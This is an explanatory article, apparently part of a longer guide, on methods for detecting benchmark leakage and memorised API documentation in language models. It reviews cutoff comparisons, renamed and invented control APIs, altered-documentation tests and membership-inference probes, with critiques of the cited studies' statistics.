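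*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) is a good example of how to interpret such a result. GPT-4.1's success rate in predicting research topics was 74.4% for periods before its stated cutoff and 72.8% for periods after it, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper does not conclude that the benchmark is free of leakage, because the two groups also differed in the number of research papers and perhaps in difficulty. It adds that, unless these differences are accounted for, the interval for the observed gap cannot show how large the effect of leakage might be.

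An evaluator who wants to show that leakage is negligible has to decide in advance how much would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its limits beforehand. In the API example, passing this test would require about 270 APIs per set, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

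A narrow interval around zero would apply only to B, and both models could still have memorised everything in A. The newer model could also have learned some correct answers from B's documentation and some outdated ones from early drafts, so that the two effects cancelled out.

### A small check on TestEval

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, used models with different cutoffs to check their results for leakage. They gave each model the name of a function in a Python program and an execution path (the sequence of lines the program runs for a particular input), then asked for an input that would produce that path. The programs came from TestEval, a benchmark built from solutions to LeetCode exercises. The researchers made the 509 paths by running the example inputs in LeetCode's exercise descriptions, so a model that had memorised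 a description could have answered by repeating one of its examples.

TestEval contains material up to April 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini has a cutoff of October 2023, while the researchers treat the other four reasoning models as having later cutoffs than the whole benchmark. They compared the share of paths that each model solved for programs from before and after October 2023:

| Model | Before | After | Change in points |
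|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.8% | 46.9% | −5.9 |
| o4-mini | 67.6% | 51.6% | −16.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2% | 59.4% | −5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8% | 48.4% | −7.4 |
| Qwen3-thinking-235b | 66.4% | 66.7% | +0.3 |

The drop in o3-mini's score is not enough to show leakage, because three of the four models that could have seen the later programs dropped too. The average change for all four was −7.2 points, slightly worse than o3-mini's. The later paths were also longer, averaging 289 statements against 220, and the models generally did worse on longer paths. Wang and colleagues conclude that the harder paths caused the drop and that leakage is "not a primary concern" for this task.

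The comparison makes leakage a poor explanation for o3-mini's drop, but the data don't fully support the general conclusion. Judging by the percentages, only about 64 of the 509 paths come from the later programs. If so, the 95% interval for o3-mini's drop is about ±13 points, even before allowing for several paths coming from the same program. The other models' changes range from −16.0 to +0.3, so their average is an unreliable baseline. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, may also have little knowledge of the later period, since *LLMLagBench* reports a detected cutoff of September 2023 for it.

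The check also has no set C. The earlier programs correspond to A and the later ones to B, and every model could have memorised the earlier ones. If all five had memorised them equally, their scores would be inflated and this comparison would not reveal it. Adding programs published after all five models would supply set C. Matching earlier and later paths by length would also be a simple improvement.

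### Codeforces and Project Euler

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison of scores before and after a cutoff in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on problems from two websites that had published new ones for years. Codeforces, which hosts programming contests, supplied 6,693 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Project Euler, which publishes mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, supplied 765 earlier problems and 72 later ones.

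On Codeforces, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 37% before the cutoff to 16% after it, and GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the later problems.

Both models have the same cutoff, so comparing them with each other could not separate leakage from rising difficulty. Roberts and colleagues compared popular problems with obscure ones instead, counting how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. If a model has memorised solutions, popularity should help it on problems from before the cutoff but not on later ones. They fitted this model separately to the earlier and the later problems:

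log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × log(difficulty) + β<sub>2</sub> × log(GitHub mentions)

Here *p* is the chance of passing a test case, or of giving the right answer on Project Euler. The researchers report the coefficients as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that popularity makes no difference, and a ratio of 1.044 means that the odds of passing rise by 4.4% each time the number of mentions is multiplied by about 2.7. These are the ratios for GitHub mentions, with 95% intervals in brackets:

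| Benchmark and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038 to 1.050) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 | 1.023 (1.017 to 1.030) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.476 (1.127 to 1.947) | No problems solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 | 1.274 (0.954 to 1.714) | No problems solved |

For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the association with popularity is clear before the cutoff and absent after it, and the two intervals do not overlap. For GPT-3.5, the intervals overlap. Its ratio is significant only before the cutoff, but that does not make the difference between the two ratios significant. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Roberts and colleagues accordingly conclude that GPT-4 was contaminated on Codeforces and draw no conclusion about GPT-3.5.

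The Project Euler ratios cannot be compared across the cutoff because no later problems were solved, so the ratio for that period cannot be estimated. Better evidence of memorisation is that GPT-4 solved any of the earlier problems. The researchers asked for the final number without letting the model run a program, and a model of that generation could hardly have worked out many such answers that way.

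The association between GitHub mentions and GPT-4's pass rate on Codeforces is small. Ten times as many mentions would raise the odds of passing by about 10%, taking a pass rate of 37% to about 39%. GitHub mentions therefore explain little of the 21-point fall. The rest could come from memorisation that does not depend on GitHub, or from changes in the problems.

The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the regression counts each test case as a separate trial. Some problems have hundreds of test cases, and a program with a mistake tends to fail many of them together. The same problem arises with ten items from one API.

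Roberts and colleagues tested whether the problems had changed and found no significant shift in difficulty or subject. However, they describe running the chi-squared test on normalised counts (shares of the total), when it should be run on the actual counts. If they did use shares, their statistic of 0.073 for difficulty has to be multiplied by the number of later problems. That gives about 100, which is above the 7.8 threshold for significance with their four difficulty bands. They are more cautious in the slides than in the paper, acknowledging "many shifts" in Codeforces and basing their conclusion on the size of the effect for GPT-4.

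### What later work found

Later studies have often found lower scores on newer programming problems, but they have also made it harder to attribute the fall to memorisation. *Multi-LCB* (2026) tested models on contest problems from 2023 to 2025 in twelve programming languages. Scores fell as the problems got newer for every model and language, from roughly 80% to 60% for the best models. The paper suggests that the models may have seen the older problems, or that the newer ones are harder.

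Problem setters may now be making programming contests harder for models on purpose. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tracked models' ratings, which measure performance against human contestants. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to about 1900 over a few recent contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggests that setters may have begun to exploit models' weaknesses to stop contestants from cheating. API tests have an advantage here because providers have no reason to choose parameter names that are hard for language models to guess.

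*AlgoBench* (2026) accounts for rising difficulty by comparing each problem with an altered version of it. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on original problems published in 2020 but 63.8% on those published in 2024. The gap between its scores on the original and altered versions shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1. Its score on the altered versions therefore fell by only about 3.5 points, so rising difficulty explains little of the fall on the originals. The change in the gap, about 15 points, is a better estimate of memorisation than the whole gap, which the paper uses. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so they could not have included most of the 2024 problems, and the 23-point gap on those must come largely from the altered versions being harder.

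The wording of the items can also affect whether a drop appears. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new contest problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their cutoffs. *Test of Time* (2025) used another model, o4-mini, to rewrite the statements of 400 of these problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the drop was no longer clear. The models may have relied on remembered wording in the original problems, or the rewriting may have evened out differences between old and new ones. The absence of a drop on machine-written questions is therefore weak evidence against leakage, and an evaluator should write the items for A, B and C in the same way.

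Averaging can also hide a sudden drop in scores. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found only gradual changes, with no "cliff". But each point on its curves is the average for all problems from a given year onwards, which would smooth out a cliff. Suppose a model scores 80% on problems from each year from 2020 to 2023 and 50% on those from 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems each year. The averages from 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 onwards are 70%, 68%, 65%, 60% and 50%, so a sudden fall of 30 points looks like a decline that gradually steepens. Separate scores for each year would show the fall between 2023 and 2024.

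## Controls: private, renamed and invented APIs

Comparing models with different training cutoffs requires an older model that is still available and nearly as capable as the newer one. If there isn't one, an evaluator can instead test the newer model on a control API that is private, renamed or invented. The model's score on the control estimates how often it guesses correctly, and a higher score on the public API suggests recall.

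| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private API | Exposure to the documentation | Naming conventions and the habits of popular frameworks | Its names may be harder to guess than the public API's |
| Renamed API | The original names, which can trigger recall | The original design, which a model may recognise | Unfamiliar names can lower a score even if the model memorised nothing |
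| Invented API | Both exposure and the original names | Whatever conventions its designer followed | It may be unlike any real API |

A control API whose names are harder to guess than the public API's makes leakage appear where there is none. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and guesses 50% of a public API's names. If it guesses only 30% of a private API's names because they are odder, the recall formula gives (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 29%, when the true figure is zero.

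### Private code and private APIs

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models found security flaws, rather than named API details, in public and private code. The public set had 100 known vulnerabilities, each from a different open-source Java project, and the private set had 35 from Teamscale, a commercial program for checking code quality. For each vulnerability, five models received the files that developers later changed to fix it and had to name the methods (functions) that needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one method the developers had changed.

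Average precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that were correct, was 56% on the open-source code and 34% on the closed code. All five models did worse on the closed code, and the drop in precision was significant for four of them. Dozono and colleagues take a significant difference as a sign of contamination, but it could also arise because the closed code is harder.

The sets were not matched for difficulty. All the private samples come from one product and one team, and the researchers acknowledge that its vulnerabilities could be unusually complex. The mix of flaws differs too, since 71% of the private samples concern access control, against 46% of the public ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 52% of the private access-control flaws but 70% of the private injection flaws, in which an attacker slips commands into a program's input. If the private set had the public set's mix, the model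 would have found about 62% of the private flaws instead of 57%. It found 76% of the public flaws, so the difference in mix explains about a quarter of the gap between the two sets. This correction is rough because the private set has only ten injection flaws.

The researchers also split the public set by date. Only two of the five models scored significantly lower on the 19 vulnerabilities published from 2023 onwards. This was a weak test because the models could have seen many of the 19 in training. All but one were published in 2023, and the models' declared cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024.

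*OOPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) performed slightly better on private APIs than on public ones. This specification generator, described earlier under the title *OpenAI for OpenAPI*, reads an API's source code. The researchers tested it on eight open-source APIs and four private ones from their campus network. With GPT-5 mini, the average F1 for request parameters was 98.7% on the private APIs and 96.4% on the public ones.

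These sets were not matched either. Some of the public APIs are awkward, such as one with nested request bodies that the model misread, and these could hide a benefit from memorisation. More importantly, the test was not closed-book, because the model had the source code. The result is good evidence that OOPS works on private code, but it does not rule out that GPT-5 mini had memorised the public APIs.

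Chen and colleagues add that no output was identical to the developers' own specification. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because OOPS assembles each file from separately generated parts and labels repeated structures automatically. The file would probably differ from the original even if the model had memorised every parameter.

Their list of errors shows how much a model can rely on convention. One public API takes the username and password as query parameters, but the model put them in the request body, where most login routes expect them. It also gave the status code for requests that create a record as 201, which is common practice, but the frameworks return 200 by default. A private API built with a popular framework may therefore be almost as easy to guess as a public one.

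A private API also has to stay private. Anyone who can inspect a company's website or mobile app may be able to see the requests it sends, so the evaluator should check that nobody has published them. Running the test sends the API's details to the model's developer, so it is worth getting the developer to agree not to train on the prompts.

### Renamed libraries

Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, created pseudo-private libraries by renaming public ones. They turned Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, into "Monkey", and the numerical library NumPy into "BeatNum". In Monkey, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. They also paraphrased the documentation so that models could not have seen its wording. They converted 101 programming problems for each library and added 50 problems for TorchData,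 a real library newer than their base model's training data.

OpenAI's Codex solved 18.88% of the Pandas problems on a single attempt, but only 1.47% of the Monkey ones. The prompt did not mention that `isin` was now `iscontain`, so a model that understood the task perfectly could still fail. The 1.47% is therefore closer to a measure of how often Codex guessed the new names, and the drop does not show that it had memorised the Pandas problems or their solutions.

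CodeGen, a much smaller model, solved 0.95% of the Monkey problems without documentation and 2.14% when the prompt described exactly the functions it needed, so lack of documentation was not the only difficulty. An evaluator who tested only without documentation could mistake weak programming for missing knowledge.

Renamed libraries become less reliable as controls once they are public, because later models may train on them. *EVOR* (2024), a study of how to supply models with documentation, tested Meta's Code Llama on the same problems and reports that it solved 80.2% of the Monkey problems with no documentation. The renamed problems had been on GitHub since 2022, before Code Llama came out, and *EVOR* suggests that the model had trained on them. This is the most likely explanation, since even a much better programmer could hardly guess names like `knowledgeframe`.

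### What renaming costs

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lower score after renaming indicates memorisation. Its tasks use TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. The model receives an English description and writes the TLA+ version. In 111 tasks, the researchers replaced the names chosen by the original authors with random strings. They then confirmed that each renamed version still worked by using the TLA+ checker, which explores every state the system can reach.

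Claude Opus 4.8 solved 28% of the original tasks and 18% of the renamed ones. Most of the difference came from the scoring. In 78 tasks, the checker looked for at least one name that was not in the description. With the original names, the model could sometimes guess a conventional one such as `TypeOK`. After renaming, it would have had to guess `Octvcq`. Its score on these 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero.

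Bisharat and colleagues then scored the same answers by what the specifications did, ignoring names. On the 90 tasks they could score this way, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1 (95% interval −0.9 to 7.3), and GPT-5's drop disappeared.

They also trained models, so they knew which tasks each had seen. They trained two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Renaming lowered scores by 4.9 points on tasks the model had not seen and by about 8.2 on tasks it had. More than half of the drop on seen tasks could therefore come from the difficulty of working with strange names. The remaining 3.3 points have an interval from −0.2 to 7.3, so they are not clear evidence of memorisation. For the open model Gemma 4 31B, renaming lowered scores on unseen tasks by only 1.3 points, so an evaluator cannot apply one model's correction to another.

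A more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigns to the correct specification, did show memory. Training on a task raised this probability for the Qwen model, and renaming removed about half of the gain. A score that counts only whole correct answers can miss such an effect.

### How to rename an API consistently

The same approach works for a web API if the evaluator puts a small translating program between the model and the real server:

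1. **List the names.** The list should cover the provider, server address, routes, parameters, reply fields and fixed values, including those in sample code and error messages.
2. **Give each name one replacement and use it everywhere.** *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts this with scrambling, which picks a new replacement at each occurrence. Scrambling breaks the links between the places where a program uses the same variable, so a lower score may just mean that the code no longer makes sense.
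3. **Preserve patterns.** If several names share a prefix, their replacements should share one too.
4. **Match how conventional the names are.** *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) lists replacements for Pandas functions that vary widely in this respect. A programmer might guess `remove_duplicates` for `drop_duplicates`, but nobody would guess `sipna` for `dropna`.
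5. **Leave ordinary English alone.** Replacing every occurrence of `words` in the Datamuse documentation would ruin sentences about words. Bisharat and colleagues had to protect 45 of their descriptions from this kind of damage.
6. **Paraphrase the descriptions.** Otherwise a model may recognise the API from the wording of its documentation.
7. **Translate in both directions.** The program turns the new names into the old ones before passing on a request, and does the reverse with replies and errors.
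8. **Check the result.** Every correct request to the original API should get an equivalent reply when translated.

For Datamuse, part of the list could look like this:

| Original | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/words` | `/terms` | Both are ordinary words |
| `max` | `count` | Both are conventional |
| `rel_jjb` | `lnk_qvd` | Both are arbitrary |
| `rel_jja` | `lnk_qvc` | The pair still differs by one letter |

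Asking for a made-up name such as `lnk_qvd` in a closed-book test is pointless, since no model could know it. Renaming is useful for measuring how much the familiar names help a model that has the documentation in its prompt or can try requests on the server.

An evaluator can measure how much of the change comes from the new names themselves by renaming a private API in the same way. Suppose a model's score falls by 12 points when the evaluator renames a public API and by 5 when they rename a private one. The 7-point difference is a better estimate than the full 12 points of how much the model's memory of the familiar names raised its score, provided that the two APIs are otherwise similar.

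### Invented APIs

An evaluator who invents an API has full control over its names. Ed G describes two invented APIs in the blog post *How I Built a Contamination-Free API to Test AI Doc Formats*. BookClub has 6 endpoints for members, books, meetings and notes, and EventForge has 10, with harder features such as partial updates. Ed G built them to compare formats for documentation supplied in the prompt, and avoided well-known APIs because models might answer from memory.

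An API like BookClub would be too easy for a closed-book test, because a model that has never seen it would probably try `GET /books` first. Inventing an API rules out recall of that API but not guessing. Designers who work from habit will choose conventional names, which are easy to guess, but if they try too hard to avoid them, they will produce an API that no company would publish.

One way to match difficulty is to invent a similar counterpart for each test item, such as pairing one oddly abbreviated optional parameter with another. Programmers who know neither API can then try to guess both sets of names. If they get 40% of the real names right and 15% of the invented ones, the invented API needs more conventional names. People do not guess exactly as models do, but a gap that large would clearly suggest that the invented names are harder to guess.

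The evaluator should also check that the model can do the task at all. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested small models on writing calls to parts of Python's standard library that they had certainly seen in training. The three model sizes got 0, 1 and 4 of 56 calls right, because they could not follow the instruction to set only the requested parameter. A low score on a new library in the same test would therefore have been uninformative.

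An open-book run with the control API is another useful check, though a capable model may still fail. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), models that received perfect descriptions of a library's functions often left out a necessary call or made it incorrectly. If a model makes these errors more often with the control API than with the public one, the control is harder to use, regardless of what the model remembers.

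When the test runs code, a model can get the correct result without using the invented function by writing its own version. *NovelAPIBench* records calls to each target function and classes solutions that never call it as "bypass". It also discards any check that still passes when the function is replaced by one that returns only zeros or nothing.

### ThaliaType: new code for familiar libraries

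Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets*, invented test code that uses real libraries. The model has to supply the full names of types, which are the kinds of object that a Java library provides. Programs import each type by its full name, but code on question-and-answer sites often gives only the short name. `Logger`, for example, could mean `java.util.logging.Logger` or `org.slf4j.Logger`, and the way the code uses it can show which is right.

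Earlier researchers had tested this on StatType-SO, a set of 267 Stack Overflow code snippets that use six libraries. The snippets and answers have been on GitHub since 2017. Dong and colleagues found all of them in The Stack v2, StarCoder2's training data, so they could use StarCoder2 as a known case of leakage and compare it with models whose training data are secret.

To get unseen code, they used Thalia, a program designed to test compilers. It generated 300 snippets, 50 for each of the same six libraries, and they named the new set ThaliaType. They also tested SnR, a tool without a language model that works out types by elimination from a list of each library's types and methods. These are the F1 scores:

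| System | StatType-SO | ThaliaType | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.7% | 27.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 24.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9% | 36.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| SnR | 93.4% | 84.3% | 9.8% |

SnR still reached about 84% precision and recall, so Dong and colleagues argue that the new snippets contain enough information to solve the task. Because the other models' scores fell about as much as StarCoder2's, they suggest that leakage affected all the models.

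The similar falls in score are weak evidence that the models saw the old answers. If the new snippets are harder for every language model, all the scores will fall either way. StarCoder2 shows how a model behaves when its training data included the old answers, but the study has no model known not to have seen them. All five have training cutoffs in late 2023, six years after the old snippets appeared.

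The new snippets are also unlike code that people write. One example has variables called `pantsuits` and `elf` and a class called `Main`. An old example has a class called `JodaTime05`, which reveals that the library is Joda-Time. The new snippets need about nine types each, compared with about five for the old ones.

The biggest difference is in how common the types are. In the new set, 994 of the 2,685 type names appear in fewer than 100 files in a large sample of GitHub code. In the old set, only 27 of 1,300 do. Dong and colleagues report the share found for five bands of frequency, which makes it possible to estimate how each system would have done if the new set had the old set's mix:

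| System | Share found, StatType-SO | Share found, ThaliaType | ThaliaType with the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 81% | 20% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 19% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 26% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 38% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| SnR | 91% | 84% | 90% |

The adjustment removes more than two thirds of GPT-4o's drop. It also makes the drops less alike, at 38 points for StarCoder2, 24 for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for GPT-4o. This fits the idea that leaked answers raised StarCoder2's old score, but it undermines the argument that similar drops show leakage in the other models too. The bands are wide and the snippets differ in other ways, so the remaining drops don't isolate the effect of leakage.

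SnR's steady score is not conclusive, because rarity affects SnR much less than it affects a language model. SnR searches a list of types, while a language model has to recall that a rare type exists. Of the new set's types that appear in fewer than 100 files, SnR found 74% and GPT-4o found 10%.

#### Changing the code without changing its meaning

Dong and colleagues also altered the snippets in three ways that left the correct answers unchanged. They replaced variable, method, class and package names with random ones, split expressions into smaller steps, and added Java keywords as comments. A model that recognised the old snippets by their wording should suffer from this, but only on the old set. Single changes mostly had small effects. With all three together, the F1 scores changed as follows:

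| Model | StatType-SO, before and after | ThaliaType, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 81.7% → 67.9% | 27.1% → 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% → 51.1% | 24.0% → 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9% → 73.8% | 36.4% → 31.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% → 83.7% | 48.2% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% → 93.7% | 49.1% → 50.2% |

StarCoder2 lost almost 14 points on the snippets it had trained on and nothing on the new ones, as expected from leakage. GPT-4o mini lost more on the new snippets than on the old ones. GPT-4o's score hardly changed on either set, so its high score on the old snippets did not depend much on exact wording.

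Even StarCoder2's result has another possible explanation. Renaming removed useful clues such as `JodaTime05` from the old snippets, but the new snippets already had random names, so they lost nothing useful. A fairer comparison would use new snippets written by people, with meaningful names and types as common as those in the old set.

#### Leaked answers and knowledge of a library

A model can name `org.joda.time.DateTime` because it memorised the StatType-SO snippet together with its imports, or because it learned the Joda-Time library from documentation and other code. Only memorising the snippet counts as leakage when measuring how well a model identifies types, because knowing the library is part of that skill, as it is for a human programmer.

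The new snippets rule out memorised test answers but not knowledge of the libraries. GPT-4o found 95% of the most common types in ThaliaType, and it must have learned many of those names in training. An evaluator checking for memorised API documentation is trying to detect that knowledge, so new questions about an old API do not control for exposure to its documentation.

### Altered documentation

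An evaluator can also test whether a model has memorised the original API by putting an altered copy of its documentation in the prompt. If the copy gives a false name and the model answers with the real one, the model has probably memorised it.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this kind of conflict on three small Llama 3 models. They recorded a model's answer to a question, added a statement that contradicted the answer, and asked again. They classed each new answer as matching the original answer, the statement or neither. When the statement in a programming task said that a function the model had used was now deprecated, all three models usually kept using it.

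The models mostly kept their original answer when given a false capital city, but mostly switched to the false answer for a more obscure fact, the winner of an Olympic gold medal. Bae and colleagues attribute this difference to capitals being more common in training data. A model that follows altered documentation may therefore still have memorised the original, only less strongly, so the test can provide evidence of memorisation but cannot rule it out.

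Datamuse allows a neat version of the test because `rel_jja` and `rel_jjb` have opposite functions:

1. **Ask without documentation.** In several fresh conversations, the evaluator asks which parameter finds adjectives for a given noun. The item is usable if the model consistently answers `rel_jjb`.
2. **Alter one detail.** The evaluator swaps the descriptions of the two parameters throughout the page, including in the examples, and changes nothing else.
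3. **Ask again with the altered page.** The prompt tells the model to answer from the page but does not mention the change.
4. **Class the answer.** `rel_jja` follows the page and `rel_jjb` follows memory. Answers that give both names or neither belong in separate groups.
5. **Repeat with the true page.** If the model makes mistakes here too, it has trouble reading the page.
6. **Repeat with a control API.** The evaluator writes two versions of an invented API's page with a similar pair swapped, and counts how often the model contradicts each.

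The control is necessary because models also ignore documentation for reasons unrelated to memory. In the tests by Ashik and colleagues, 42% of the answers that failed to follow an API change left the change out. A model might contradict the altered Datamuse page in 30% of answers and the invented API's pages in 4%. That difference would be good evidence of recall, because both tests require the same reading and no convention of API design favours `rel_jjb` over `rel_jja`.

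A conventional name would make the result much harder to interpret. If the altered page calls the page-number parameter `pg` and the model writes `page`, it may have learned that name from thousands of other APIs. OOPS made this kind of mistake with the login parameters even though the correct code was in the prompt.

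## Probing for remembered documentation text

The tests so far check the API names in a model's answers, but an evaluator can also test whether the model has memorised the documentation's wording. A model that reproduces or recognises a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. Testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data is called membership inference.

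Four kinds of probe are in common use, and they need different access to the model:

| Probe | Access needed | Example with API documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a passage | The model's replies | Give the first half of a description and compare the model's continuation with the rest |
| Picking the original | The model's replies | Mix a passage with three paraphrases and ask which is the original |
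| Measuring probability | The probability the model gives each token of a supplied text | Check whether the real page surprises the model less than similar unseen pages do |
| Searching the training data | The complete training data | Look up a sentence, or a name such as `rel_jjb` |

### How the four probes work

A completion probe is only informative if the rest of the passage is hard to predict. Almost any model could finish "Returns a list of all", but few could produce the next 50 tokens of a particular reference page without having seen it. Chat models usually need an instruction as well as the opening words. They may also refuse to reproduce published text, and an evaluator should count refusals separately from failures. In a variant called name cloze, the evaluator hides a name inside a passage and asks the model to fill it in. With API documentation, this is a closed-book question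 with the original wording as a hint. A model that supplies `rel_jjb` for the official description but not for a paraphrase probably remembers the wording.

Picking an original is easier than reproducing it. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, gave models a passage from a book along with three paraphrases written by another model. For an API, the question could look like this, with invented descriptions:

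```
Which of these is word for word from the API's documentation?
A. Finds adjectives that writers often put before the given noun.
B. Returns the adjectives most commonly used with the noun supplied.
C. Lists frequent adjectives for whichever noun you specify.
D. Retrieves popular adjectives that typically describe your noun.
```

Models tend to favour certain answer letters, so the researchers asked each question in all 24 possible orders of the four options. A model that picks the original in 18 of the 24 scores 75%, against 25% for random choice. They compared the score for a suspect book with the average for books published too recently to be in the model's training data. Passages in a real test should be much longer than the ones above, since one-line descriptions give a model little to recognise.

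Probability probes work because training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. Averaging over all the tokens works poorly, because models also assign high probability to conventional sentences they were not trained on. Min-K% Prob therefore averages only the least probable tokens. Suppose a description has ten tokens, two of which spell an odd parameter name. A model that was not trained on the page gives those two a probability of 1% each and the other eight 50%, while a model that has memorised it gives all ten 50%. The average log-probability is −1.48 for the first model and −0.69 for the second. If only the lowest fifth of the tokens count, the averages are −4.61 and −0.69, so the difference is five times as large. Duarte and colleagues point out that such methods cannot be used on models that return only text.

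Searching the training data is the only probe that checks exposure directly. Dong and colleagues used it to establish StarCoder2's leakage. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built an open-source tool for this search and applied it to three models with public training data. The index for the largest, OLMo 3, takes up 52 terabytes and took at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build. Most developers do not publish their training data, even when they publish the model's weights.

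A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model remembers it, and it may not identify the source. Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences from a collection written by volunteers, and 826 of them also occurred in full in OLMo 3's training data. Long passages and unusual names are therefore better search terms than short sentences. A search for exact wording can also miss a page that someone has reformatted or rewritten. If the model under test is a finished assistant, the search has to include its post-training data.

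### Technical books behind a paywall

The closest published parallel to a test on API documentation uses programming books. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied the DE-COP test to 34 O'Reilly Media books, including *RESTful Web API Patterns and Practices Cookbook*. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled text. Every book has both public and paywalled text, because O'Reilly makes the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four free to read.

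The researchers split the books into 13,962 paragraphs of roughly 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They asked OpenAI's models to pick the originals and averaged the results for each book. For each model, they compared books from before its training cutoff with books from after it, leaving out books from the cutoff year and two set aside for calibration.

Their main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen older book has a higher score than a randomly chosen newer one, so 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

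| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, paywalled text | AUROC, public text | Originals picked in unseen books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 (0.28 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.86) | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.83) | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.84) | 57% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 (0.60 to 0.96) | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) | 78% |

As the last column shows, comparing the models' raw scores would be misleading. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time in books it supposedly could not have seen, because it is good at telling human writing from machine paraphrases. The AUROC removes much of this advantage by comparing books within each model. But Rosenblat and colleagues expect the test to stop working on single paragraphs once a model picks more than about 96% of unseen originals. Current models may be much closer to that limit than GPT-4o was.

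GPT-4o's result for paywalled text is unlikely to be pure chance. When the researchers shuffled the labels "before" and "after" among the books 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUROC of 0.82 or higher. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 when any single book was left out. The result also held when two other models wrote the paraphrases.

The intervals are wide because GPT-4o's test used only 24 books, and only five of them came out after the cutoff. GPT-4o may have seen parts of two of those five, because O'Reilly sells draft chapters before publication. *Building Green Software*, published in March 2024, had been available in draft since July 2023, and nine of the sixteen chapters of *Deciphering Data Architectures* were online before the cutoff. If GPT-4o had trained on these drafts, its true AUROC would be higher than the measured one, but excluding the two books leaves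 only three that it could not have seen. Beta documentation can cause the same problem in an API test.

The comparison between training vintages is weaker than it looks in the table, because the models were tested on different sets of books. GPT-3.5 Turbo's AUROC compares seven books from 2020 with 19 from 2022 onwards, while GPT-4o's compares 19 books from 2020 to 2022 with five from 2024. The gap between the models could also be due to their size or design. A difference in differences using only the books from 2022 and 2024 would be fairer, since GPT-3.5 Turbo should have seen neither group, but it would use only eleven books.

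#### A control with the same cutoff

Besides exposure, older and newer books differ in the technology they cover and may differ in style. To check whether such differences could explain GPT-4o's score, Rosenblat and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff, on the same books. If something about the older books made their originals easier to spot, GPT-4o mini should also have scored well, but its AUROC was close to 0.5.

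This control makes a general change in style a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. GPT-4o mini is smaller, so it may have been unable to use clues that GPT-4o could. It may also have been trained on the same books and retained less of them. The interval for its score, 0.28 to 0.83, is wide enough to include GPT-4o's score. A better control would be a model of similar ability and the same cutoff whose developer is known to have left the books out, but such models are rare.

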